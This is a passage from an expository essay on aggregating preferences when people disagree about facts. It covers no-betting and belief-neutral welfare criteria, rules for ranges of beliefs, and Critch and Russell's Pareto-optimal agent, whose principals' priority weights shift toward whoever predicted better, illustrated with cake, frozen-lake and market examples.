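This can be shown with a game in which one player picks a state and her opponent picks a party. The first player receives that party's gain from the new act in that state. A shared belief that makes everyone gain is a random choice of states that guarantees her a positive average payoff. A set of weights is a random choice of parties. By the minimax theorem, the first player can guarantee a positive average payoff unless the opponent has weights that hold her average payoff to zero or less in every state. In the race, equal weights do this because Ann's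 gain is always Bob's loss.

The approach depends on treating beliefs differently from tastes. Suppose two people each have an apple and a banana, and one likes apples twice as much as bananas while the other has the opposite taste. Now suppose two people with a dollar each can bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel, which one gives a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The formulas for the utilities and the gains from trade are the same in both cases. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler approve of swapping the fruit because tastes can't be wrong, but they don't count the oil bet as an improvement because the two beliefs can't both be right. They concede that the distinction disappears for anyone who regards subjective probabilities only as parts of a formula that represents preferences.

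Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The earlier reply that Ann and Bob may share their own prize as they like does not cover these institutions. A regulator could ask a fund and its trading partner to name one belief under which both would gain, without finding out what either believes.

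The freedom to use any shared belief is also a weakness, as they acknowledge. Suppose we add a third state to the race, which Ann and Bob both consider impossible. In this state act a gives each of them a prize and act b gives them nothing. If both believed that this state had a 1% chance and that the horse otherwise had an even chance of winning, both would prefer a. So a now dominates b, although only the list of states has changed. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the rule may also be too strict for people who face uncertainty without a single probability function.

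### When every reasonable belief gives the same verdict

The no-betting rule can withhold approval from a bet, but it can't rank the bet below not betting, because both bettors prefer to bet. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, wanted a criterion that could rank it lower. In a story they use, the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson disagreed about what a pillow was filled with, and each was 90% sure that he was right. They bet $100. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected a profit of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but whatever was inside, together they would end up $50 poorer.

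The belief-neutral criterion counts every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. The agent chooses weights on the parties' utilities. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if its weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one. The agent calculates each sum using the same belief for all parties and ignores which option they prefer under their own beliefs.

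A second version needs no fixed weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative, which can vary with the belief, would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. By Stiglitz's estimate, Wilson would lose $80 on average on the bet itself, so Wilson could give him the $80 and they could keep the pillow.

In the race, acts a and b tie if Ann and Bob have equal weights. With unequal weights, one act is better if E has probability 0.9 and the other is better if E has probability 0.1, so the acts are unranked. Both acts are efficient, since exactly one person gets the prize either way.

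The two 2014 rules also disagree about trades that combine insurance with a bet. Suppose a wheat farmer earns 5 in a wet year and 15 in a dry one, a rice farmer earns the reverse, and each one's utility is the logarithm of income. Each thinks there is a 70% chance of the weather that is bad for their own crop. They could insure each other completely and have 10 each in any year. But both prefer to full insurance a contract that gives the wheat farmer 12 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one, and the rice farmer the rest.

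The no-betting rule approves the move from no trade to this contract, since both farmers would also gain if they thought wet and dry years equally likely. If they had already insured each other, it wouldn't approve a move to the same contract, because that move is a pure bet. So the result depends on whether a broker sells the insurance and the bet together. With equal weights, the belief-neutral criterion ranks full insurance first, the contract second and no trade last whatever the farmers believe, because their utilities add up to 4.61, 4.56 and 4.32 in every year.

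This criterion can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose 100 motorists know that ten of them will have an accident, but each is certain that they will be among the other 90. Seat belts would prevent $1,000 of damage per accident, and wearing one costs each driver $50 in inconvenience. Every motorist therefore opposes a seat-belt law. Under any average of their beliefs, however, they lose $10,000 in total without the law and $5,000 with it, so the criterion favours the law. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic. They limit the criterion to cases where the agent has evidence that some beliefs are distorted, so a difference in starting probabilities is not enough to justify using it.

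This criterion is often inconclusive. If Wilson had instead suspected that the pillow was poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public, the bet's total value would have been positive under his belief and negative under Stiglitz's.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler question the restriction to averages of the parties' beliefs. In their example, Amy gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. They both accept a trade from which Amy gains if the first state is more likely than the third, and Bruce gains if the second is more likely than the first. A shared belief that supported the trade would have to make the second state more likely than the first and the first more likely than the third. No average of their beliefs does, since none makes the second state more likely than the third. The trade still passes the no-betting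 rule, which allows shared beliefs that are not averages of the parties' own. One reason to allow them is that when two people disagree, at least one is wrong, and it is hard to rule out that both are.

Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that their criterion is meant to detect losses from disagreement, not from shared mistakes. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) returns to this problem by studying which belief a planner should select when the parties conflict and the planner fears that their beliefs are misspecified.

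### When the parties have ranges of beliefs

Suppose the French government thinks the chance of severe global warming under some policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) use this example to ask which probabilities a European policymaker should consider. They call a government's preference unambiguous if it holds for every probability in that government's range. Their main rule requires the policymaker to respect any unambiguous preference that all the governments share.

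If the parties' utility functions are independent, the agent must maximise a weighted sum of them, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The agent may use only probabilities that fall within the range of every party given positive weight. For the European policymaker, this leaves probabilities from 40% to 50%.

The agent must be more certain than either government. If the ranges were 10% to 50% and 50% to 90%, it would have to settle on exactly 50%, and if there were even a small gap between them, it would have to ignore one government altogether. The rule therefore rewards overconfidence, because a party that is sure of a single number forces that number on the agent, provided the party has any weight at all.

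In the race, Ann and Bob each have one exact probability, so the agent must copy one of them and prefer a. This problem would not arise if their ranges of plausible probabilities overlapped. At any probability in both ranges, one of them would prefer b unless the probability was exactly one half, so they could not both clearly prefer a. In general, an agreement between parties with overlapping ranges passes a weak form of the no-betting test, because a belief they share makes the option at least as good for everyone.

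For parties whose ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues restrict the rule to common-taste acts, where everyone ranks all lotteries over the possible outcomes the same way. The agent's utility function must again be a weighted sum, but its probabilities can be any averages of probabilities that at least one party finds plausible. The European policymaker can then use anything from 10% to 60%. An agent can therefore satisfy this rule by considering every belief that Brunnermeier and colleagues call reasonable. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) similarly derives a set of beliefs that contains only weighted averages of the individual ones.

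Kurata and Nakamura proposed the Pareto\* rule for lotteries in 2026, but it also suggests another way to treat the race. Under this rule, the agent must not rate b at least as high as a, because neither Ann nor Bob does. An agent that considers every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and puts a weight of 0.4 on Ann leaves the two acts unranked, which satisfies the rule. With equal weights, the agent would break the rule, because it would rate a and b as equal under every belief.

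### When agreement survives the evidence

Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers parties who disagree about the laws behind a random process and learn as it unfolds. His rule requires the agent to respect shared preferences only if they remain stable in the long run. This implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, but the agent's beliefs need only satisfy a weak compatibility condition.

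Suppose the horse runs many races. Ann starts as if she had seen nine wins and one loss, and Bob as if he had seen one win and nine losses, so their probabilities for the first race are 0.9 and 0.1. After 60 wins in 100 races, Ann's probability is 0.63 and Bob's is 0.55, so Bob now prefers b. Both prefer a only while the numbers of wins and losses differ by fewer than eight, so their agreement can't be stable in the long run. If all start-ups like Agnes's had the same unknown chance of success, her agreement with Barry would last if that chance were above one in six.

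This is a natural way to tell whether an agreement rests on a passing error, but many decisions, such as the gentlemen's duel and L's bridge, are made only once. The rule also hardly limits the agent's beliefs, so it would let the agent give the horse a 99% chance of winning the first race, even with no evidence beyond what Ann and Bob have.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante Ngamo, 2024) applies the Pareto rule only to sequences of acts on which the parties' probabilities come closer and closer together. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature may still agree that its tenth decimal digit is about equally likely to be odd or even. This again makes the agent's utility function a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, without needing a long run of evidence, and it works for parties with many different attitudes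 to ambiguity.

### The race and the start-up compared

The table assumes non-negative weights and that each party has one exact probability.

| Rule | Race: a against b | Start-up: deal against no deal | Beliefs the agent may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Pareto | no constraint | no constraint | one weighted average of the parties' beliefs |
| No-betting | unranked | deal dominates | no constraint |
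| Belief-neutral, fixed weights | tie if weights are equal, otherwise unranked | deal superior | all weighted averages at once |
| Unambiguous Pareto | prefer a | prefer the deal | only the belief of the party it copies |
| Common-taste Pareto | no constraint | no constraint | any set of weighted averages |
| Long-run agreement | no constraint | prefer the deal if the chance of success is above one in six | almost any |

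Restricted Pareto doesn't apply to the start-up because Agnes and Barry disagree about its chances. The common-taste rule doesn't apply either, because they rank the outcomes differently: failure costs Barry money but leaves Agnes no worse off than having no deal. An agent that satisfies either rule and gives both people some weight will still approve the deal, because every average of their beliefs puts the chance of success between 30% and 90%, and both gain in expectation whenever it is above one in six. In the race, by contrast, the averages run from 10% to 90% and include 50%, where Ann's and Bob's interests swap.

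## What does a Pareto-optimal policy look like when its principals disagree about the facts?

The rules in the previous section suit an observer who judges other people's agreements from outside. Alice and Bob might instead build an agent together and decide in advance how it will behave. Each then judges a policy only by how well it would serve them according to their own beliefs.

When principals disagree about the facts, a Pareto-optimal policy evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and over time it shifts weight towards the principal whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed. The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked this out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter treatment, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*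 (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) adds an experiment.

Critch's aim was practical, as developers of advanced AI disagree widely about how hard it is to make it safe. According to *New paper* (2017), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, formal ways of settling such disagreements could make a jointly owned system more attractive than a race to build separate ones.

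### A separate model for each principal

A partially observable decision process describes an agent acting in a world that it can't see completely. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the world's current state. The agent then chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. After a fixed number of steps the process ends, and a utility function assigns a number to the whole sequence of states. A policy can base each action on everything the agent has observed and done so far, but not on the states themselves.

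In Critch's setting, each principal has their own process, which combines a model of the world with a utility function. The models can contain different states, and they can differ about how likely each starting state is, how actions change the state and how states produce observations. They must have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps. Since a policy only links observations to actions, each principal can use their own model to calculate the policy's expected utility.

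Critch also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, and he calls the assumption about beliefs critical. It excludes cases like Mongin's urn, where Ann and Bob would have changed their answers after hearing each other's. In Critch's setting, Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which by Aumann's result can happen only if their prior probabilities differ.

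### From policies to weights

The agent can choose at random between policies before its first step, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, even though each principal calculates expected utility with their own model. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the set is a polygon, and policies that don't randomise achieve its corners.

By the convexity result from an earlier section, a Pareto-optimal policy then maximises

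w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Here E1 is an expectation calculated with Alice's model, and E2 is one calculated with Bob's.

The three papers attribute the case of shared beliefs to Harsanyi's theorem, but strictly speaking it follows from the convexity result.

### A hidden coin toss

The weighted sum doesn't show how the policy should use its observations. To find out, Critch turns the problem of serving two principals into an ordinary single-agent problem.

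The weighted sum w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2] is a policy's expected payoff in a process that begins with the toss of a weighted coin, whose result the agent never sees. With probability w1, the world then follows Alice's model and the payoff is Alice's utility. With probability w2, it follows Bob's model and the payoff is Bob's utility. A policy is therefore best for this process exactly when it maximises the weighted sum.

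The coin is a fiction, and nobody has to believe that Alice's values are correct if and only if she is right about the facts. Critch acknowledges that people often regard such a mixture of "is" and "ought" as a mistake. But the coin shows how the agent avoids the impossibility results for parties with different beliefs. The agent has one set of probabilities, which covers the coin and everything after it, but the value it assigns to an outcome also depends on how the coin landed. The impossibility results exclude this kind of state-dependent utility.

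### How observations change the weights

In the combined process, every observation is evidence about which model the coin selected. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that it selected Alice's model or Bob's are proportional to w1·P1 and w2·P2, where P1 and P2 are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's models assign to the observations so far, given the agent's actions. The actions are not evidence about the coin. The policy picks them based on what the agent has seen and done, so their probabilities are the same under both models and cancel out.

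The last step uses a principle from the mathematician Richard Bellman, which is that the remainder of an optimal plan must be optimal from wherever the plan has led. After each history h, the policy must therefore choose the action that maximises the expected payoff, given what the agent now believes about the coin. This means maximising

w1·P1·E1[U1 | h, action] + w2·P2·E2[U2 | h, action].

The calculation runs backwards from the final step, because an action's value depends on what the policy will do later. Conversely, a policy that follows this rule after every history maximises the original weighted sum. The policy needs to follow the rule only after histories that its own choices can produce, since no principal's expected utility depends on what the agent would do after an action it never takes.

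The numbers w1·P1 and w2·P2, scaled to add up to 1, are the principals' priority weights at that moment. In an example of Critch's, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Suppose they start with equal weights. If the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.2, so her priority weight rises from 50% to 82%. If they don't appear, the factors are 0.1 and 0.8, and her priority weight falls to 11%. Alice loses more by being wrong than Bob does because her forecast was more confident.

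If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P1 always equals P2, so the ratio of the weights never changes. Both expectations also use the same probabilities, so the policy maximises the expected value of w1·U1 + w2·U2, which is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if Alice and Bob disagree only about something on which the agent will never receive evidence, but the policy must still calculate Alice's expected utility with her model and Bob's with his.

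The theorem extends to any number of principals, with one product of a starting weight and a probability for each.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who own it jointly. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. The robot sees the cake, then either halves it or gives it all to one of them.

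Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each expects 20. Both therefore prefer the first policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. By the time it chooses, it has seen the cake and nobody still disagrees about the colour, so the colour has no effect on the weighted sum. If r is the weight on Alice, the robot compares 30r for giving her the cake, 20 for halving it and 30(1 − r) for giving it to Bob.

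| Fixed weight on Alice | Robot's choice | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | half each | 20 | 20 |
| above 2/3 | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie, a possibility Critch and Russell's proof has to cover. But Alice never gets more than half the cake, so her expected utility is at most 20. Likewise, when her weight is 2/3, Bob's expected utility is at most 20. So no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

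With shifting weights, the result depends on Alice's starting weight. A red cake multiplies the ratio of her weight to Bob's by 9, and a green cake divides it by 9. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if the new ratio is above 2, gives Bob the whole cake if the ratio is below 1/2, and splits the cake in half otherwise.

| Starting weight on Alice | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
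|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The bet is optimal for any starting weight between about 18% and 82%. The table doesn't include always halving the cake, because no starting weight leads to it.

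When the starting weight is exactly 2/11, the policies worth (18, 29) and (27, 27) tie, and so does every random mixture of the two, such as the one worth (22.5, 28). Critch points out that principals who want a particular compromise of this kind need to specify more than the weights.

### When colour is worth knowing

Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone holding the stakes in a trivia bet. Alice and Bob may have no use for the fact that Michael Jackson was born in 1958, not 1959, but if they bet $100 on it, the person holding the money needs to know which year is right.

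A Pareto-optimal robot may spend resources to learn facts its principals disagree about. Suppose it can divide the cake in the dark or turn on a light first. If Alice and Bob have equal starting weights, each expects 20 in the dark and 27 with the light on. The robot should therefore turn on the light even if doing so lowers each person's utility by 6 units, much as Stiglitz and Wilson were willing to ruin a pillow to settle their bet.

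The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and halving the cake produces 40. Under the no-betting rule, a move from halving to betting would not count as an improvement, because no shared belief would make both Alice and Bob want it. Alice gains from the move only if the probability of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if it is below one-third. This is an objection to the principals' goal, not to the theorem, which only describes what that goal requires.

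Disagreement doesn't always lead to a bet. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red, Bob is only 60% sure of green, and they start with equal weights. A red cake raises Alice's priority weight to 0.6 and a green one lowers it to 0.4. Both weights lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the robot halves the cake either way. Alice and Bob both prefer this in advance, because the bet has an expected value of only 0.6 × 30 = 18 for each of them, compared with 20 for half a cake.

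The weights still shift in this case, and if they start out less equal, the shift can change what the robot does. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.4, a red cake raises it to 0.5 and the robot halves the cake. A green cake lowers it to about 0.31, and the robot gives Bob the whole cake.

### What happens after many cakes

Now suppose the robot divides a new cake every day and the utilities add up over the days. Alice still thinks that each cake has a 90% chance of being red, and Bob thinks that each has a 10% chance, whatever colours came before. They start with equal priority weights. After one red cake, Alice's weight is 9 times Bob's. After three red cakes, the ratio is 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, and three green cakes would make the weights equal again. If the first cake is red and the second green, the weights are equal on the second day and the robot halves that cake.

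At the start, Alice expects a utility of 27 on the first day, 27.9 on the second and about 29.2 on the third, and Bob expects the same for himself. Each of them expects to eventually receive almost the whole cake every day.

If 60% of the cakes turn out to be red, both are wrong, but Alice is closer, and her priority weight eventually approaches 100% because their beliefs never change. If they instead learn as Ann and Bob did in the repeated horse races, with Alice starting as if she had already seen nine red cakes and one green one, and Bob as if he had seen the reverse, three red cakes produce a ratio of 165 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. In the long run, as both come to predict red about 60% of the time, the ratio settles near 26 to 1, which is still very unequal.

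### The same formula in economics

Economists found this pattern earlier, when they studied who gains wealth in markets. According to Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, whether a consumer survives in a Pareto-optimal allocation or sees their share dwindle to nothing depends only on discount factors and beliefs. If principals differ in both, the weight on each one at step t is their starting weight, times their discount factor to the power t, times the probability they gave to the observations.

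QuantEcon's lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* considers a planner who divides one unit of a good between two people in every period. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. The planner maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, using each person's own beliefs to calculate that person's expected utility. The best division gives each person a share equal to their priority weight. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility and the robot could cut the cake anywhere, it would give Alice 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one.

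According to the lecture, competitive markets with a full range of contracts lead to the same allocations as such a planner, for suitable starting weights. The shift in priority therefore occurs even without an agent designed to produce it, because people with different beliefs place the same bets by trading.

The speed of the shift depends on how far each person's beliefs are from the truth. In a simulation in the lecture, the first person thinks a random quantity between 0 and 1 is equally likely to take any value, and the second thinks it tends to be high. They start with equal weights, and the results are averages over 10,000 simulated histories of 100 periods. The first person's share ends at 100% when they are right and at 0% when the second person is right. When a fair coin toss in every period decides which of the two beliefs describes the quantity, neither person is right, but the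 first person's beliefs are closer to the truth overall, and their share averages 92% at the end.

### The trouble with a weight of zero

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell define a policy as Pareto-optimal if any other policy that is better for one principal is worse for another. They claim that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The "only if" part is correct, but the "if" part can fail when a weight is zero.

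Suppose the cake comes with a candle, which adds 5 to Bob's utility if he gets it and doesn't affect Alice's. One policy gives Alice the cake and Bob the candle, for utilities of (30, 5). Another gives Alice the cake and throws the candle away, for utilities of (30, 0). With a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, both policies have the maximum weighted sum, 30, so the claim implies that both are Pareto-optimal. But the second is not, because the first is better for Bob and no worse for Alice.

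Critch's version from the same year and the 2018 paper avoid the gap with a weaker definition, which counts a policy as Pareto-optimal unless another policy is strictly better for both principals. Throwing the candle away meets this definition, because no policy can give Alice more than 30. The equivalence with weights of at least zero is then exact, but "Pareto-optimal" now covers policies that waste things one principal wants. The abstract of the 2018 paper still describes the stricter idea, a policy that can't be improved for one principal without making things worse for the other.

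Another way to close the gap is to keep the strict definition and require both weights to be positive. According to *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020), maximising a sum with strictly positive weights always gives a Pareto optimum. The converse fails for some convex sets, such as the quarter disc in an earlier section, where the point (1, 0) is undominated but requires a weight of zero. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that every undominated point of such a set is still a limit of points that maximise a sum with positive weights. Critch and Russell's set has only flat edges and finitely many corners, so every policy that is Pareto-optimal in the strict sense maximises some sum with positive weights.

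Positive starting weights don't prevent all waste, because a priority weight can still fall to zero later. Suppose Bob was certain the cake would be green. If it turns out to be red, his priority weight falls to zero and the robot can throw his candle away. The policy is still Pareto-optimal in the strict sense, because Bob thought a red cake was impossible when he and Alice chose the policy, so what the robot would do in that case didn't affect his expected utility.

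### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested an agent of this kind in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple computer game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal by moving north, south, east or west. In the slippery version, each move fails with probability 0.2 and the agent ends up on a neighbouring square it didn't choose. In the other version, every move succeeds.

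The grid has two kinds of goal. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that moves never fail. The second wants it to reach goal 2, in the top-right corner, and believes that the ground is slippery. The agent always knows which square it is on, but it doesn't know which principal's model describes the ground or, because of the hidden coin, which goal will give a reward.

The researchers calculated a policy for the combined process with point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. They then ran the same policy on both kinds of ground.

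The agent first headed for goal 2 on ground where moves never fail. After eight successful moves in a row, at the ninth frame of the recording, it turned downwards and went to goal 1. Each move succeeds with probability 1 under the first principal's model and 0.8 under the second's. Eight successes therefore multiply the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. If the first principal had started with a weight of 20%, for example, its weight would have risen to about 60%.

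On slippery ground, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had given failure a probability of zero, so their priority weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No number of later successes could have restored that weight. If the first principal had allowed even a 1% chance of failure, the slip would have shifted the ratio by a factor of 20, and a long enough run of successes could have reversed the shift.

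The researchers also examined how the losing principal would view the agreement over time, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may want to end the cooperation. For every position along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own model and averaged the rewards.

| Actual ground | Agent's path | Losing principal | Their expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
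| moves never fail | towards goal 2, then to goal 1 after eight successes | second | high until the ninth frame, then falls sharply |
| moves fail 20% of the time | to goal 2 after the first move fails | first | collapses as soon as the move fails |

The second principal's optimism is consistent with their beliefs. They thought each move had a 20% chance of failing, and a single failure would have given their goal all the weight, so during the first eight moves they could keep expecting the evidence to turn in their favour. But each move without a slip brought the agent closer to changing direction.

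The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The agent followed a policy calculated to be optimal for the combined process, so the shift in priority shows that the method was implemented successfully, not that other agents would behave this way. In the reviews that the conference NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee objected that the grid had very few states and that the agent could always see its position, although the theorem covers worlds it can't see completely. The same referee argued that the work is planning, not reinforcement learning, because the agent receives both models in advance and learns nothing from rewards. Another asked for experiments in more varied, partially observable environments.

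## Should priority go to whoever predicted better?

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is a little counterintuitive. When one principal predicts better than the other, the agent relies more on that principal's model of the world, which seems sensible, but it also gives more weight to what that principal wants. If Alice predicts the colour of a cake correctly and Bob doesn't, she is no hungrier than he is as a result. The shift in priority looks arbitrary as a judgement about whose interests matter, but more reasonable as the payout of a bet that both of them wanted to make.

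### A bet that no single belief supports

The previous section showed that the cake bet isn't an improvement on an equal split under the no-betting rule, because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob want it. Mongin's objection applies too, since Alice wants the bet only because she expects red, and Bob only because he expects green.

Consider an observer with a single probability q for red and a weight of r on Alice. The observer values the bet at 30 × (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)) and the split at 20, so the bet is better only if

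(2q − 1)(2r − 1) > 1/3.

With equal weights, the left side is zero whatever the observer believes, so the observer always prefers the split. An observer who is 90% sure of red prefers the bet only if Alice's weight is above about 0.71. Critch's agent can choose the bet at equal weights because its hidden coin ties each person's values to that person's beliefs.

The case against the bet is that at least one of them must be wrong. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 in total, but no division of the cake can give them more than 40 between them. The result is even worse if settling the bet leaves them with less to share. If it requires a light that takes 6 from each of them, one ends up with 24 and the other with −6, when they could have had 20 each without the light.

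A defender of the bet can reply that the cake is Alice and Bob's to share as they like, as Ann and Bob could say about their prize, but only if no one else bears the loss. If Alice and Bob are teachers and the cake is for their two classes, an agent that serves the children has little reason to care that both teachers agreed to the bet.

### How fast the loser's weight falls

The speed of the shift depends on a measure of error called relative entropy. For each possible observation, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to the probability the forecaster gave it, and we average these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. The result is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other.

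If 60% of the daily cakes are red, Alice's fixed forecast of 90% has a relative entropy of 0.31, and Bob's forecast of 10% has a relative entropy of 0.75. The logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's increases by the difference, an average of 0.44 a day, so the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.55 a day. After 30 days with 18 red cakes, it is more than 500,000 to 1.

A principal can have the smaller relative entropy even if their estimate is further from the true frequency. Suppose 90% of the cakes are red, and Alice predicts 99% while Bob predicts 80%. Alice is off by 9 points and Bob by 10, but her relative entropy is 0.14 and his is 0.04, because she gave green cakes a probability of only 1%. After 90 red cakes and 10 green ones, Bob has about 48,000 times Alice's weight.

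When two principals are equally wrong, the ratio of their weights never settles. For example, if half the cakes are red, forecasts of 90% red and 10% red have the same relative entropy. After 100 cakes, there is a 92% chance that one principal has at least 81 times the other's weight, purely by luck.

Rewarding the better forecaster also doesn't produce a good forecast. If 60% of the cakes are red, the agent ends up acting on Alice's forecast of 90%, although the average of the two forecasts, 50%, would have been much closer. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same point about markets, where selecting the most accurate trader loses the accuracy that comes from opposite biases offsetting each other.

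### What economists proved about markets

Trading can shift wealth between people with different beliefs in the same way as Critch's agent shifts priority. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that if traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, the price of a contract on an event is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities for that event. If Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, a contract on red costs 0.50. After one red cake, Alice has 90% of the wealth and the price is 0.82.

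Economists had long argued informally that markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of this for an economy whose assets yield random dividends. If some traders have correct expectations and all traders discount the future equally, everyone who survives has correct expectations. Blume and Easley later extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy of bounded size, and so to any market in which people can trade contracts on every event. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in these economies, provided that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the less they have, and worth enough when they have almost nothing.

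*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) gives an intuitive reason. Suppose Alice is certain that 90% of all cakes will be red in the long run, and Bob is certain that 10% will be. Each then gives probability zero to every endless sequence of colours that the other thinks possible. So each is willing to trade everything they would own in the sequences they consider impossible for more in the others. If the true figure is 90%, Bob ends up with nothing, because he traded away everything he would have owned in that case.

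So the bargain is fair only to the extent that Bob is as certain as he claims. People who say "10%" rarely mean that they would give up everything if the long-run figure turned out to be 90%. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's observation that even individualist societies do not let people sell themselves to consume more in the present. An agreement that could permanently end a person's influence over a powerful AI system resembles such a sale.

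The market results also depend on several conditions:

- **Patience.** A trader's chances of survival depend on the logarithm of their discount factor minus their relative entropy. Suppose a coin is fair. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who thinks it lands heads 42% of the time will drive out one with a discount factor of 0.97 who knows the truth.
- **Complexity.** Among people who learn by Bayes' rule and could all discover the truth, the market favours those with fewer quantities to estimate. If Bob estimated a separate chance of red for each day of the week, he would eventually forecast as well as Alice, but his share would still shrink towards zero.
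- **Complete markets.** If people can't trade contracts on every event, optimists can push an asset's price so high that well-informed traders prefer to consume now. Their low savings then drive them out.

A policy that can respond to every observation corresponds to a market where every contract is available. An agent that can settle only some of its principals' disagreements is closer to an incomplete market, where these results don't guarantee that the more accurate party wins.

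### Will the loser pay?

Critch and Russell note that such agreements could make negotiations more successful if the principals stay willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. In the frozen-lake experiment, a single slip left the first principal with no reason of their own to keep the agent running.

In the cake example, suppose either person can walk out after seeing the cake and get a utility of 5. When the cake is red, Bob would walk out rather than accept nothing. But if the robot halves the cake a quarter of the time and otherwise gives it all to Alice, Bob gets 5 on average and Alice gets 27.5. If the robot does the reverse when the cake is green, each of them expects 25.25 in advance, which is less than the 27 they would expect if neither could walk out, but more than they would get from splitting. If walking out were worth 10, they would each expect 23.5, and if it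 were worth 20, no bet would be possible.

The losing principal's beliefs can also help keep the agreement in place. After three red cakes, Alice has 729 times Bob's weight. If Bob still thinks each new cake has a 90% chance of being green, he expects to catch up in about four days. If he learned from the red cakes, he would lose hope much sooner, so the principals most likely to honour such a contract may be those who never update their beliefs.

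Alice and Bob could also limit their losses by resetting the weights every morning, as Pitis's procrastinator reset its stored numbers, so that the robot treats each cake as a separate bet. Both would then expect 27 every day, whereas without the reset their expectations rise towards 30. If 60% of the cakes are red, Bob averages 12 a day with the reset instead of falling towards zero. The reset isn't Pareto-optimal by their own estimates, but each gives up at most a tenth of what they expected, and the loser always has a reason to come back the next day.

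Critch and Russell leave such cases to future work. They recommend modelling principals who keep some control over the system after it is built, since real principals usually do.

### Will they tell the truth about their beliefs?

Someone has to supply the agent with each principal's model of the world. One referee of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues thought the scheme solved this problem by itself. The scheme gives priority to whoever supplied the model that best explains the observations, so the referee thought principals would gain by providing accurate models and not by cheating.

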